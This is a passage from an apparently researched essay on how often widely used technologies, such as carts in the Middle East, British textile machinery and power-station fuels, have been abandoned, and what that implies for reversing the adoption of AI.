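# How often widely used technologies have been reversed, and what this implies for advanced AI

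## What counts as a reversal of a general-purpose technology

People sometimes give up widely used technologies. Shipping companies stopped sending three-masted sailing ships across the oceans, governments banned lead in petrol, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. How often this happens, and why, matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and companies are now deciding how far to build it into work, administration and war. If widely used technologies almost never go away, a decision to deploy AI is close to permanent and caution has to come before deployment, whereas a mistake would be easier to repair if societies have often given up such technologies.

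Some people argue that nobody can withdraw a technology as useful as AI. Others point to nuclear power, which several countries have abandoned, and to weapons banned by treaty. Both sides may be right about their own examples, because these are different kinds of cases. Distinguishing them requires defining the class of technology to which AI may belong and what it means to reverse a technology.

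### What makes a technology general-purpose

A general-purpose technology is one that industries across most of an economy can use, that keeps getting better or cheaper over a long time, and that gives the firms that adopt it new reasons to invent things of their own. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the term in *General Purpose Technologies: Engines of Growth?* (1995), where they called these three properties general applicability, technological dynamism and innovational complementarities.

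The electric motor illustrates the last criterion. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one central shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped make Ford's assembly line possible. Better motors made it worth redesigning factories, which in turn increased demand for motors. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, point out that in the 1995 model this feedback can also hold a technology back, because weak demand discourages producers, and their poor product then discourages users. So the theory allows a general-purpose technology to stall, at least while it is young.

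*Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, takes a longer view, starting with the domestication of plants. It defines a general-purpose technology as a single recognisable technology that begins with much room for improvement, comes into wide use across the economy, has many different uses and creates many spillovers. The economists later expanded the test to six characteristics, which they explain in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They also relaxed the requirement for many uses. One generic use is now enough if most of the economy relies on it, so the printing press and the three-masted ship qualify.

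Two of the six characteristics are directly relevant to reversal. The first is that the technology has no close substitutes. Without electricity, no combination of other technologies could run a computer or an electron microscope. This condition is not strict, since gas companies competed hard with electricity companies for household customers in the 1930s. The second is that the technology starts out crude, with few uses, and becomes general-purpose over time. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but there is no obvious date when it did so.

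Both conditions bias the record towards permanence before any cases are counted. A technology without close substitutes is hard to give up, almost by definition. A technology that stalls or fails early never enters the class, and historians apply the label late, mostly to technologies that have survived. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right features but never became efficient enough to spread.

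### Whether AI belongs in the class

The most detailed case for counting AI as a general-purpose technology concerns generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or computer code on request. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, tested it against three criteria close to those of 1995: wide adoption, knock-on innovation and continuing improvement in the core technology. Improvement was the easiest to show. They cite one estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. They also compared two Nvidia graphics chips, from 2007 and 2024, and found that the price of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 24% a year. Their examples of knock-on innovation included coding assistants, better control software for robots and tools that turn a doctor's dictation into clinical notes.

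Adoption was the hardest criterion to argue. The same economists called the overall case "compelling" in 2025, but claimed only "suggestive evidence" in a shorter article for a peer-reviewed journal, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026). The adoption figures they collected there vary widely. The US Census Bureau found about 17% of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. Most of the gap probably arises because the Census sample consists overwhelmingly of smaller firms, while McKinsey's leans heavily towards large corporations. Among American workers, the polling company Gallup found that half had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. The daily figure probably matters more for reversal, because an employer can take away a tool that staff have tried far more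 easily than one they depend on every day.

Other economists reach similarly cautious conclusions. The OECD's 2025 working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* concludes that generative AI appears to have the defining characteristics, though the evidence is still early. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, considers AI a likely general-purpose technology but adds that its contribution to productivity has so far been modest. This is only weak evidence against classifying it as one. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power had been in use for decades before its gains showed up in British productivity after 1830. Bekar and colleagues exclude economy-wide effects from the definition entirely. They give the example of the laser, which is used in shops, hospitals and astronomy but spread without any sudden, visible effect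 on the economy as a whole.

Vannuccini and Prytkova are the main dissenters, calling the label "general-purpose technology" premature for AI and possibly wrong. They argued partly that an AI system could do only the task it was trained for. That no longer holds, because they wrote before ChatGPT, and a single model now drafts letters, writes software and answers customers. Their other argument still holds. They see AI as a "large technical system", closer to the Internet than to a single invention, in which algorithms, computing hardware and data each have their own industry and rules. But Bekar and colleagues describe electricity in much the same way, as a cluster of generators, transformers and transmission lines that no single invention can represent, so the two labels may differ less than the dispute suggests.

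There is also an older dispute about whether the category is meaningful. The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to be grouped together. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent citations to argue in 2004 that electricity itself fails the test, because inventions in other fields cited electrical patents less broadly than chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues replied that a patent for a household appliance or a computer need not mention that the device uses electricity. Since electricity can fail one version of the test, no single statistic will settle whether AI qualifies. It seems fair to treat AI as a probable general-purpose technology that is still early in its spread.

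### Kinds of reversal

In the broad sense, a reversal is a large and lasting fall in the use of a technology that had already spread. People arguing about AI often use the term for several different things, which the table separates.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | A technology spreads from its first users to common use | Electric lighting moves from a few buildings into nearly every workplace |
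| Strict reversal | Use falls by at least half from its peak and stays down for 25 years, and no substitute does the same job as well or more cheaply | Builders in western Europe largely stop making Roman-style concrete after the western empire falls, and for centuries have nothing equal to it |
| Replacement | Use falls because something else does the same job better or more cheaply | Iron steamships take over ocean trade from three-masted sailing ships |
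| Restriction of a use | A ban or limit covers one application, and the underlying technology stays in use | Governments ban lead in petrol for cars, and battery makers go on using lead |
| Non-deployment | Developers or governments decide against building or releasing a technology before it has spread | Many countries ban the cloning of human beings before anyone is known to have done it |
| Re-adoption | A technology returns after people gave it up or restricted it | Japan restarts nuclear reactors from 2015, having shut all of them after the Fukushima accident |

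There is no accepted threshold for a strict reversal. The one used here is our choice, and other numbers would be defensible. A fall of half is large enough to exclude the ordinary ups and downs of a market. Twenty-five years is long enough to exclude most pauses, whereas a ten-year rule would include some shutdowns that governments later undid. Because the period is so long, a strict count will always miss the most recent cases, and nothing abandoned after 2001 can qualify yet.

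The condition about substitutes matters most. When steamships replaced sailing ships, merchants could still move goods by sea, and at lower cost. A long list of such cases would show that technologies can disappear, but not that a society can decide to go without what a technology provides, which is what people usually want to know when they ask whether anyone could withdraw AI. In practice, replacement can be hard to distinguish from deliberate withdrawal. A government may tax or restrict an old technology until its rival becomes cheaper, and the sales figures will then look like ordinary replacement even though political decisions caused much of the change.

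Non-deployment differs from all the others because it happens before the technology is in use. A country that bans human cloning has no clinics to close, no staff to retrain and no customers who depend on the service. Such cases are good evidence that restraint is possible, but weak evidence about the harder task of removing a technology that firms and households already rely on.

### How scope changes the answer

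A reversal can cover one product, one use, one country or the whole world, and the same event can be a complete reversal at one level and hardly a change at another. British Airways and Air France retired the supersonic airliner Concorde in 2003, while air travel overall kept growing. Cars no longer run on leaded fuel but still use lead batteries. Germany has stopped generating nuclear power, yet world nuclear output remains close to its peak. A worldwide reversal requires far more, because all or at least most of the countries able to use the technology have to give it up.

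The claim that AI "can be reversed" has the same four readings. A company can retire a chatbot, a city can forbid its police to use facial recognition, and a national regulator can block a service, all without much effect on the use of AI elsewhere. Even if the claim is true in each of these cases, it may be false for the world as a whole.

Whether a technology has been reversed also depends on how broadly it is defined. The Victorian steam engine survives only in specialised niches. But steam turbines, which Field credits with the decisive part in making commercial electric power possible, still generate much of the world's electricity. So whether people gave up steam depends on whether "steam" means the piston engine or any method of getting work from boiling water. Bekar and colleagues, who face the same difficulty, define a technology, strictly speaking, as the knowledge of how to make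 and use something, and conclude that a general-purpose technology rarely has a definite date of disappearance. On that definition, abandoning a technology would mean forgetting how to make and use it, which seldom happens once people have written it down. The measure of strict reversal therefore considers use rather than knowledge.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which some outcome occurred. The set of cases treated as comparable is the reference class, and the choice of class can affect the base rate more than anything in the cases themselves.

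Suppose, with invented numbers, that societies have reversed one of 20 general-purpose technologies and nine of 30 weapons and hazardous products. The base rate of reversal is 5% for the first group, 30% for the second, and 20% (10 of 50) for the two combined. A forecaster who places AI in the first group would start from a 5% chance of reversal, while one who uses the combined group would start from 20%, even if they agree on every historical fact and know the same things about AI.

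A reversal rate based on a small class is also uncertain. Even if none of the 20 general-purpose technologies had ever been reversed, the true rate could be well above zero. If each had a 14% chance of reversal, a set of 20 would still show no reversals about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). That calculation treats the cases as independent, but railways ran on steam engines and the Internet runs on computers, so their fates are linked. Twenty linked cases provide less information than 20 independent ones. The rate also covers each technology's whole history so far, so it does not give the chance of a reversal in the next ten years.

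The examples that people cite most often to argue that AI could be reversed are not general-purpose technologies. The list of 24 in *Economic Transformations* includes neither nuclear power nor any of the weapons that treaties now ban. The economist Vernon Ruttan did count nuclear energy as general-purpose in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), but that is hard to defend on the criteria above. Nuclear stations have one main use, generating electricity, and coal, gas, water and wind can generate it too. Electricity is the general-purpose technology here, and a country that closes its reactors keeps using it.

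Banned weapons have a narrow set of users, and few civilian industries build on them. Chemical weapons are also only one application of industrial chemistry, and the states that renounced them kept their chemical industries, so the treaty looks like a restriction on one use of that chemistry. On this view, weapons treaties are a reasonable precedent for banning particular military uses of AI. They offer much less guidance on whether a society could remove AI from its offices, hospitals and factories. Giving up electricity or the computer would be a closer comparison for that.

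## Why widely used technologies usually stay in use

Most technologies that become common stay common because people would be worse off without them. A mill owner of the 1840s who went back to spinning cotton by hand would soon have lost his customers to competitors. Even slightly older machines could ruin a firm. William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade (the minister for commerce), told the House of Commons in 1843 that a new factory in Bolton had opened in the depth of a depression because it had slightly better machines, while factories whose machines were only a little older could not stay open (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). Owners under that kind of pressure can hardly give up a productive machine, whatever they think of it.

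How useful a technology is depends on the alternatives. Even the wheel fell out of use across much of the Middle East once camels carried goods more cheaply than carts. But a technology's advantage over the next best option tends to grow with time, because people stop making the older equipment and lose the skills to use it. A bank that wanted to return to paper ledgers, for example, would have to find clerks who knew how to keep them.

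Owners also spend money on buildings, equipment and training that are worth little without the technology, such as the factories they rearranged around the electric motor. They cannot get that money back, so it no longer counts when they decide whether to switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory's machines cost £10 per unit of output to install and £6 to run. Before installing them, the owner would prefer any alternative that cost less than £16 in total. Afterwards, switching saves money only if the alternative costs less than £6, including its own installation. When the machines wear out, the owner compares alternatives with the full £16 again, so a government that wants to phase out a technology will probably meet less resistance if it waits until the equipment is due for replacement.

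### Arthur's model of lock-in

Some technologies become more valuable to each user as others adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an introduction to the subject for economic historians, gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track width if more of the lines they connect with use it. Producers may also improve a technology as they sell more of it. Economists call both effects increasing returns to adoption.

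The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled what happens when two such technologies, A and B, compete. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. Some prefer A and some prefer B. Someone who prefers A gets a payoff of a from A itself and a smaller payoff, b, from B. Each earlier adopter of the same technology adds a further r. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the newcomer compares a + r·n_A with b + r·n_B, and chooses B when

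n_B − n_A > (a − b)/r.

People who prefer A choose B anyway once B's lead in adopters is large enough. With a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, the critical lead is 2/0.1 = 20. If 30 people have chosen A and 50 have chosen B, each option is worth 13 to a newcomer who prefers A. One more adopter of B raises its value to 13.1, and the next person who prefers A will choose B. People who prefer B were already choosing it, so from then on everyone chooses B and its lead can only grow, which is called lock-in.

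Until then the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival. If the two kinds of user are equally common and their preferences mirror each other, the lead behaves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin tosses. It eventually reaches 21 in one direction or the other, after an average of 441 (21²) adopters. The order in which the early adopters happened to arrive decides which technology wins, and the winner need not be the better one. Arthur had already shown in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that such accidents can determine the outcome under increasing returns, whereas in many economic models they average out.

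In the same example, a modest subsidy achieves little once B's lead is large. When B leads by 21, a payment of slightly more than 0.1 is enough to persuade a newcomer who prefers A to choose it. When B leads by 1,000, the payment has to exceed 98, almost ten times what A would be worth to that person if it had no other users. Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in.

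A large lead does not always protect a technology. Facebook had to overcome Myspace's lead, since Myspace was the larger network until the late 2000s. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of Arthur's work cites Facebook's victory as an example of a company that got ahead and then dominated. Real users can join two networks at once, which Arthur's model does not allow. Even in the model, a much better rival can attract users despite a lead: if a exceeds b by 100, B's lead has to pass 1,000 before newcomers who prefer A choose B.

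The model explains why a technology can survive against a rival but not why it would survive a ban, because everyone in the model chooses A or B and nobody can outlaw either. A government that could enforce a ban on B would leave every newcomer with A, however far behind A was. A ban might even help the users. Suppose 1,000 people who prefer A have all ended up with B. Each gets 108, and anyone who moved to A alone would get about 10, but if they all moved together each would get 110. They stay with B because they have no way to move together, which a legislature can provide. If there is no A to move to, however, each of them would lose the full 108 under a ban, so lock-in can make a ban harmful to users and unpopular, though not impossible.

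### Organised interests

Whether a legislature acts against a technology depends partly on who would lose. The firms that sell it and the workers whose jobs depend on it could lose a lot, so they have good reason to organise. Often more people would benefit from its removal, but each would gain little.

Enthusiasm for a new technology can also lead to laws that its owners later defend. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), a critical magazine article, describes American laws from the Clinton years that in effect exempted web companies from taxes and from liability for what appeared on their sites. Companies that grow under such laws can spend part of their earnings to keep them in place.

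Some groups, though, have an interest in limiting a technology's use. Producers of a rival technology and workers who expect to lose their jobs may want the government to restrict it. Firms that already use the technology may want to keep it from their competitors. British textile manufacturers wanted this for much of the Industrial Revolution.

### Competition between states

A government may keep a technology it would rather give up, because it fears what other states will do with it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than people's choices do. Scholars mostly use the phrase as a criticism, but Dafoe defended a limited version, which he called military–economic adaptationism.

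The argument is based on selection. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them. Some arrangements produce more wealth or military force, and societies that have them tend to conquer or outcompete the others, unless the others copy them first. Eventually, most of the surviving societies use the technologies that gave this advantage, even if many of their leaders disliked them. A leader can still refuse, but the country then risks being conquered or outcompeted. The philosopher Christopher Bertram had earlier argued in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* that more advanced technology raises the chance that a state or culture survives. This probabilistic claim is weaker and easier to defend, since many technologically weak states have survived behind mountains or with the help of strong allies.

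Dafoe also set limits on the claim. He thought determinists and their critics could both be right under different conditions, most importantly at different scales of analysis. Competition leaves little room for refusal across a continent of rival states over a century, but the decisions of officials, firms and protesters matter a good deal in one city over five years. Competition has this effect only when rivals can exploit a refusal. Tokugawa Japan had few such rivals when it restricted firearms, during a long peace with little threat from abroad. The technology must also contribute to wealth or power, as general-purpose technologies usually do and most hazardous consumer products do not.

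Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They accepted that regulation could hold back AI-driven growth, but thought that holding it back would generally require lasting global coordination, which might be infeasible because the incentives to deploy AI are strong and training costs are falling.

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this picture, or at least the confidence with which it is often held. They stress that inventions have several sources, that development branches at many points, and that social groups negotiate over which branch to follow. They argue that a technology looks inevitable mainly in retrospect, after people have forgotten the alternatives. Technology and Society cites the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen for the point that a mistaken belief in technological destiny still has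 effects when influential people hold it. Dotson (2015) extended the study of such beliefs to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley doctrine that firms should not need approval before launching something new.

The atomic bomb is a good test of the disagreement. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The letter helped start the American programme, which aimed to build a bomb before Germany did. Technology and Society points out that Germany never mounted a sustained effort, so the United States faced little actual competition from it. This supports the historians, because a mistaken belief about competition had the effect that Dafoe attributes to actual competition. But the Soviet Union was in a real rivalry with the United States when it tested its bomb in 1949.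 Choice and error seem to have strongly influenced when the first bomb appeared and who built it, but they are less convincing as reasons to think that all the great powers would have gone without one for long.

### Britain's ban on exporting machines and skills

If competition forces states to adopt a technology, a leading state might try to keep it from its rivals. Britain tried this for well over a century. In the 1690s Parliament banned the export of frames for knitting stockings, and in 1718 it acted against recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers. France continued to recruit them. John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, spent decades obtaining samples and tools for the French government and enticing experienced English workers to move there, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*.

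The restrictions became much broader in the 1780s. In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy lists new textile acts in 1781 and 1782 and acts for the metal trades in 1785 and 1786. The 1786 act also covered equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament extended the recruitment rules to cover coal miners.

A notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, set out the penalties. Anyone who recruited a skilled worker for a foreign country faced a £500 fine and a year in prison for each worker, and double for a second offence. Exporting tools for the wool or silk trades was punished by a £200 fine and loss of the tools, and later statutes applied similar penalties to machines for cotton, iron and steel, including models and plans. Ships' captains and customs officers who knowingly let the goods through could be fined £100. Workers who stayed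 abroad for more than six months after an official warning lost their property in Britain and the right to inherit there. Half of each fine went to whoever brought the case.

Skilled workers left despite the ban on their emigration. Some apparently lied to officials about their trade. Jeremy quotes a cutler, Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his tools. When customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he replied, quoting a satirical poem, that the blame for such an oath lies with whoever demands it. In 1824 a parliamentary committee found it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop determined workers from leaving, according to Hansard. The law had even kept some workers abroad, because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they came home. Parliament repealed the ban that year.

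Machines were only a little harder to smuggle. Exporters took them apart and shipped the pieces separately, often through the coastal trade. Customs officers struggled to tell banned machines from permitted ones, and the banned list covered old designs but not newer, more valuable ones. When officers seized parts, the owners could buy them back for a nominal sum and export them after all, because nobody else wanted an incomplete machine. France encouraged the smuggling. According to Hansard, Joseph Hume told the Commons in 1825 that France charged a 35% duty on machines that Britain allowed to leave but readily admitted any machine whose importer swore that it had been smuggled.

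In practice, the ban on exporting machinery worked more like a heavy tax on foreign buyers than a barrier, because machines could be smuggled out at a known price. The mathematician Charles Babbage cited evidence from a Mr Galloway that insurance on illegal exports cost 30% to 40%. Gladstone estimated that manufacturers who relied on smuggled machines had once paid 50% more than their British competitors.

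That tax gave foreign engineers a reason to build the machines themselves, and the emigrants helped teach them how. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone admitted that 1838 was a year of unusual speculation. By 1843 foreign-built machines cost only 20% to 30% more than British ones. Gladstone expected repeal to save foreign manufacturers 5% to 10% on a machine, after freight and import duties. Since machinery made up about 5% of the value of the finished goods, the ban gave British manufacturers a cost advantage of at most half of one per cent.

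Meanwhile Britain's ban on exporting certain machines had become hard to explain. Workers could leave freely after 1824, and Britain had long exported steam engines. It also exported tools that foreigners could use to make the banned machines, and officials granted licences for much of the rest. William Huskisson, then President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in 1825 that he was already allowing some exports on an authority that was "perhaps not strictly legal", according to Hansard. Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, complained that the ban sacrificed machine makers to machine users. By 1843 most cotton and woollen manufacturers no longer objected to exports, and the main opposition came from the flax industry.

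In August 1843, Charles Hindley, who represented a cotton-spinning town, opposed Gladstone's bill to end the ban on exporting machinery. He argued that the government could stop the exports by making manufacturers register every machine they built. He also wanted British industry to have cheaper food and raw cotton before foreigners got its machines. The Commons defeated his amendment by 96 votes to 18, according to Hansard. Ministers then moved the measure into a customs bill, as The Spectator reported that week, and it became law the same year.

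Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted repeal, and they had reason to exaggerate the smuggling. One of them, Joseph Brotherton, put the previous year's legal exports at £500,000 and assumed that smugglers had moved twice as much. Gladstone conceded that experience had for some time seemed to confirm Britain's monopoly, and that hardly anyone abroad was making machinery in 1825. The bans may have delayed foreign competitors by years or even decades, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the general lack of engineering skill on the Continent. Parliament also never tried Hindley's register. Still, Jeremy concluded from the Board of Trade's own records that the policy became steadily more contradictory and less enforceable, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it.

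Britain tried to stop its spinning machines from spreading abroad while its own mills kept using them, and the ban was meant to make that use more profitable. The case is therefore little evidence about whether Britain could have given up mechanical spinning. It does suggest that a country that gave up a valuable technology could not count on keeping it from others, since Britain failed to do so even as the leading producer.

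### Where reversal should be likeliest

If these forces explain why technologies persist, reversal should be most likely where the forces are weak. An acceptable substitute reduces what users lose and gives them something they can all switch to. Since replacement does not count as strict reversal, the best candidates for reversal are technologies whose alternatives are somewhat worse or more expensive, but good enough for people to accept the loss.

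A country can also give up a useful technology at less risk if it has no strong rivals, or if it and its rivals give it up together and can check that the others have done so. Finally, control is easier when the technology has few suppliers. British officials had to watch every port, and any workshop could make a part. A government has a much better chance of controlling a technology if it has to supervise only a handful of plants or a single scarce material.

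General-purpose technologies usually meet none of these conditions. They have no close substitutes, rival states depend on them, and many firms supply them. They should therefore be reversed less often than weapons or hazardous products. A clear case of a country giving one up for decades, while strong rivals kept it and no good alternative existed, would count against this explanation.

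## Technologies displaced by cheaper rivals or lost with the skills behind them

*Economic Transformations* lists the wheel and writing among 24 general-purpose technologies, and whole regions have gone without each of them for centuries, though no government ordered it. In the Middle East, pack camels replaced carts because they were cheaper. Greece lost writing when the palaces that employed scribes fell. The loss of carts fits the explanation that people keep a technology as long as it beats the alternatives, but the loss of writing is harder to explain that way because the Greeks had nothing to replace it with.

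### Why the Middle East stopped using carts

Wheeled transport seems to have begun in the Middle East, and carts, wagons and chariots were common there in ancient times. The historian Richard Bulliet (1973), in *Why They Lost The Wheel*, concluded that they all gradually disappeared from the region during the first four or five centuries AD, or perhaps a little earlier. The French traveller Volney still found no carts or wagons in Syria in the 1780s. Arabic and Persian had hardly any words for building or driving them. Bulliet became curious after realising he had studied Arabic for seven years without learning the word for "wheel" (Piore 2015, *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*). People gave up wheels only for transport, since potters still used them and Syrians kept their huge waterwheels.

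Bulliet first points to cost. A camel carried 300 to 500 pounds on its back and walked at about two and a half miles an hour, no slower than an ox cart. It ate desert plants that were otherwise useless, and its saddle needed little wood, which was scarce. Nomads bred the animals, so a farmer or merchant could rent one. The Roman emperor Diocletian's price edict of 301 set camel transport about 20% below wagon transport. Hitching camels to wagons was impractical because nobody in the region had a harness that let a camel pull a heavy load.

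Camels had most of these advantages long before carts disappeared, so cost does not explain the timing. People in southern Arabia had probably domesticated camels in the fourth millennium BC, but kept them mainly for milk. Bulliet argued that the settled empires then shut camel breeders out of the market for centuries by fortifying their desert frontiers, while merchants from the settled lands ran the caravan trade. The breeders took control of the desert trade routes after they developed a saddle suited to fighting and replaced the bow with a long lance, which made use of a camel rider's height. They gradually moved into farming districts, where farmers began to rent camels and gave up their more expensive wagons, until the wagon makers went out of business.

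Bulliet thought the roads decayed because carts had disappeared, which reversed the usual explanation. People build roads for wheels, and without carts they had less reason to repair them. Dry ground also suits carts better than the mud of rainy Europe, and Turks on the Central Asian steppe drove carts without any roads. Once carts had gone, towns grew in ways that would have made it hard to bring them back. Builders put steps in the middle of streets, and some lanes narrowed suddenly from eight feet to two.

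Carts disappeared from different regions at different times. They had already gone from the central Middle East when the Islamic conquests spread camel breeding further, and they then disappeared from Egypt, Spain and most of modern Turkey. This may be why some economists date the loss to the second half of the first millennium. Ox carts survived in northern Turkey and on the humid Caspian coast of Iran, and wagons survived in Central Asia, where people had better harnesses. From the 11th century, Turkish migrants brought a few wagons back to the Middle East, but in most areas wheels became common again only after 1800, first on European-style city carriages and later on cars and lorries.

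The evidence that carts disappeared is strong, because travellers' reports, paintings and vocabulary are all consistent with it, but the evidence on cost is weaker. Diocletian's edict set legal maximum prices at one date, and traders may have charged different prices. A 20% saving on long journeys also does not explain why a farmer would stop using a cart to bring in the harvest from a nearby field. Perhaps small users had to give up their carts once wagon makers had lost their main customers.

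Camels did the same job for less, so this was a replacement rather than a strict reversal. But camels were perhaps only a fifth cheaper, and that was enough to remove wheeled vehicles, a general-purpose technology, from a large region for more than a thousand years. Traders compared camels with the carts they knew, and could not take account of the inventions that wheeled vehicles would later make possible elsewhere.

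### How fuels replaced one another in power stations

Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, found 245 declines in the use of coal, oil or gas for generating electricity over ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018. They covered the world, its main regions and 105 countries, each with an electricity supply of more than 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about the level of Costa Rica.

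They then concentrated on declines of more than 5% of total electricity supply over a decade. This measure can differ greatly from the percentage fall in the fuel itself. Suppose a country's total supply stays at 100 units. A fall in coal from 40 units to 34 counts because it is 6% of total supply, although the country still burns 85% as much coal as before. A fall in oil from four units to zero does not count because it is only 4% of total supply.

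The 147 cases above this threshold include recent government pledges to phase out coal. For closer study, Vinichenko and colleagues selected 43 declines that had already happened in systems larger than 100 TWh a year. Of these, 37 were in single countries, five in regions and one worldwide. The table shows some of the fastest declines in small and large systems, from the data they published with the article.

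| Country and period | Fuel | Fall, as a share of total electricity supply | Main replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan, 1999–2009 | Oil | 64% | Gas |
| Denmark, 1972–1982 | Oil | 58% | Coal |
| Syria, 2007–2017 | Oil | 55% | None (electricity use collapsed) |
| Ireland, 1979–1989 | Oil | 49% | Coal |
| United Kingdom, 2007–2017 | Coal | 30% | Renewables other than hydropower |
| Ukraine, 1991–2001 | Coal | 26% | None (electricity use collapsed) |
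| United Kingdom, 1988–1998 | Coal | 25% | Gas |
| Spain, 1976–1986 | Oil | 25% | Coal |
| France, 1974–1984 | Oil | 23% | Nuclear power |

In 36 of the 43 cases in the data from Vinichenko and colleagues, other energy sources replaced the declining fossil fuel. The main replacement was another fossil fuel in 16 cases, renewables such as wind and solar power in 11, nuclear power in eight and hydropower in one. Denmark replaced most of its oil with coal and later replaced much of that coal with renewables. In the other seven cases, the main cause of the decline was a fall in electricity use. All seven were in the Soviet Union or its successor states, where industry collapsed and, later, war reached Ukraine's coalfields. The 43 cases overlap, since a decline in a large country can also appear in the figures for its region.

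Large systems changed more slowly. Of the 11 declines of 30% or more, ten happened in countries that used less than 50 TWh a year. In systems above 1,000 TWh, declines rarely exceeded 10% in a decade, though American coal fell by 19% between 2008 and 2018. A large system has more kinds of power station and more political interests, so the same pressure is less likely to affect all of it at once. The only worldwide decline above the threshold was in oil, which fell by 5% of supply between 1977 and 1987, mostly because coal and nuclear power grew. No primary source of energy has declined worldwide across all its uses since the Industrial Revolution began.

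Some declines in fuel use did not last. Vinichenko and colleagues excluded 97 of them from their main analysis because use returned to its starting level within ten years.

Market prices were only part of the cause. After the oil crises of the 1970s, governments worried about relying on imported oil and promoted coal and nuclear power. Vinichenko and colleagues found that rapid declines almost always involved strong state policy as well as new technology. The British government began to weaken the coal industry in the 1980s, but the fastest fall in coal power came about 30 years later. Even with government support and good substitutes, replacing a fuel could take decades, and electricity itself stayed in use throughout.

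### Henrich's model of lost skills

People can also lose a technology without replacing it if those who know how to make it do not pass on the skill. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used Tasmania to explain how this might happen. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the 18th century, Aboriginal Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the Australian side of the strait had hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

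Tasmanians once had at least some of the technologies they later lacked. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared altogether. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island by about 3,800 years ago, and the islanders later refused fish that Europeans offered them. Henrich thought they had probably also lost warm sewn clothing, since their ancestors may have used some of the bone tools to make it.

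His model assumes that Tasmanians were as able as anyone else. In each generation, learners try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment. The average skill changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N).

Here z̄ is the average skill, Δz̄ is the change in it, and N is the number of people in the pool of learners. α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. Both α and β depend on how hard the skill is to learn. ε is a constant, about 0.577, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term lowers the average skill because copying is imperfect, and the second raises it because the best person in a larger group is likely to be further above the average.

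For a difficult skill with α = 8 and β = 1, ln N is about 8.29 with 4,000 learners, so average skill rises by 0.87 per generation (−8 + 0.577 + 8.29). With 800 learners, ln N is about 6.68 and average skill falls by 0.74. The break-even point is about 1,670 learners, from the formula N* = e^(α/β − ε). For an easier skill with α = 5, it is only about 83, so that skill keeps improving even in the smaller group.

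Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners for a given skill. He started with a population of 4,000, counted only one sex because men and women did different work, and excluded children and older adults. A drop to 800 learners from a larger connected population could explain why Tasmanians lost some difficult skills while their stone tools slowly improved, and why the lost skills did not return. Someone might reinvent a good fishing spear, but the next generations would copy it badly and lose it again.

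The model applies only to skills that people copy with errors. If copies are perfect, as they are for a computer file such as a trained AI model, α and β are both zero and nothing decays, however few people make the copies.

Some archaeologists have proposed that Tasmanians made sensible choices for a cold, wet island, for example because seals were better food than fish. Henrich replied by comparing them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder place and hunted similar animals, yet had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and good canoes. The Fuegian population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's and had contact with groups further north. Henrich also cited the Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose settlers must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early 20th century their descendants had only flimsy bamboo rafts,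 although they had the materials to build something better.

### Objections to the Tasmanian case

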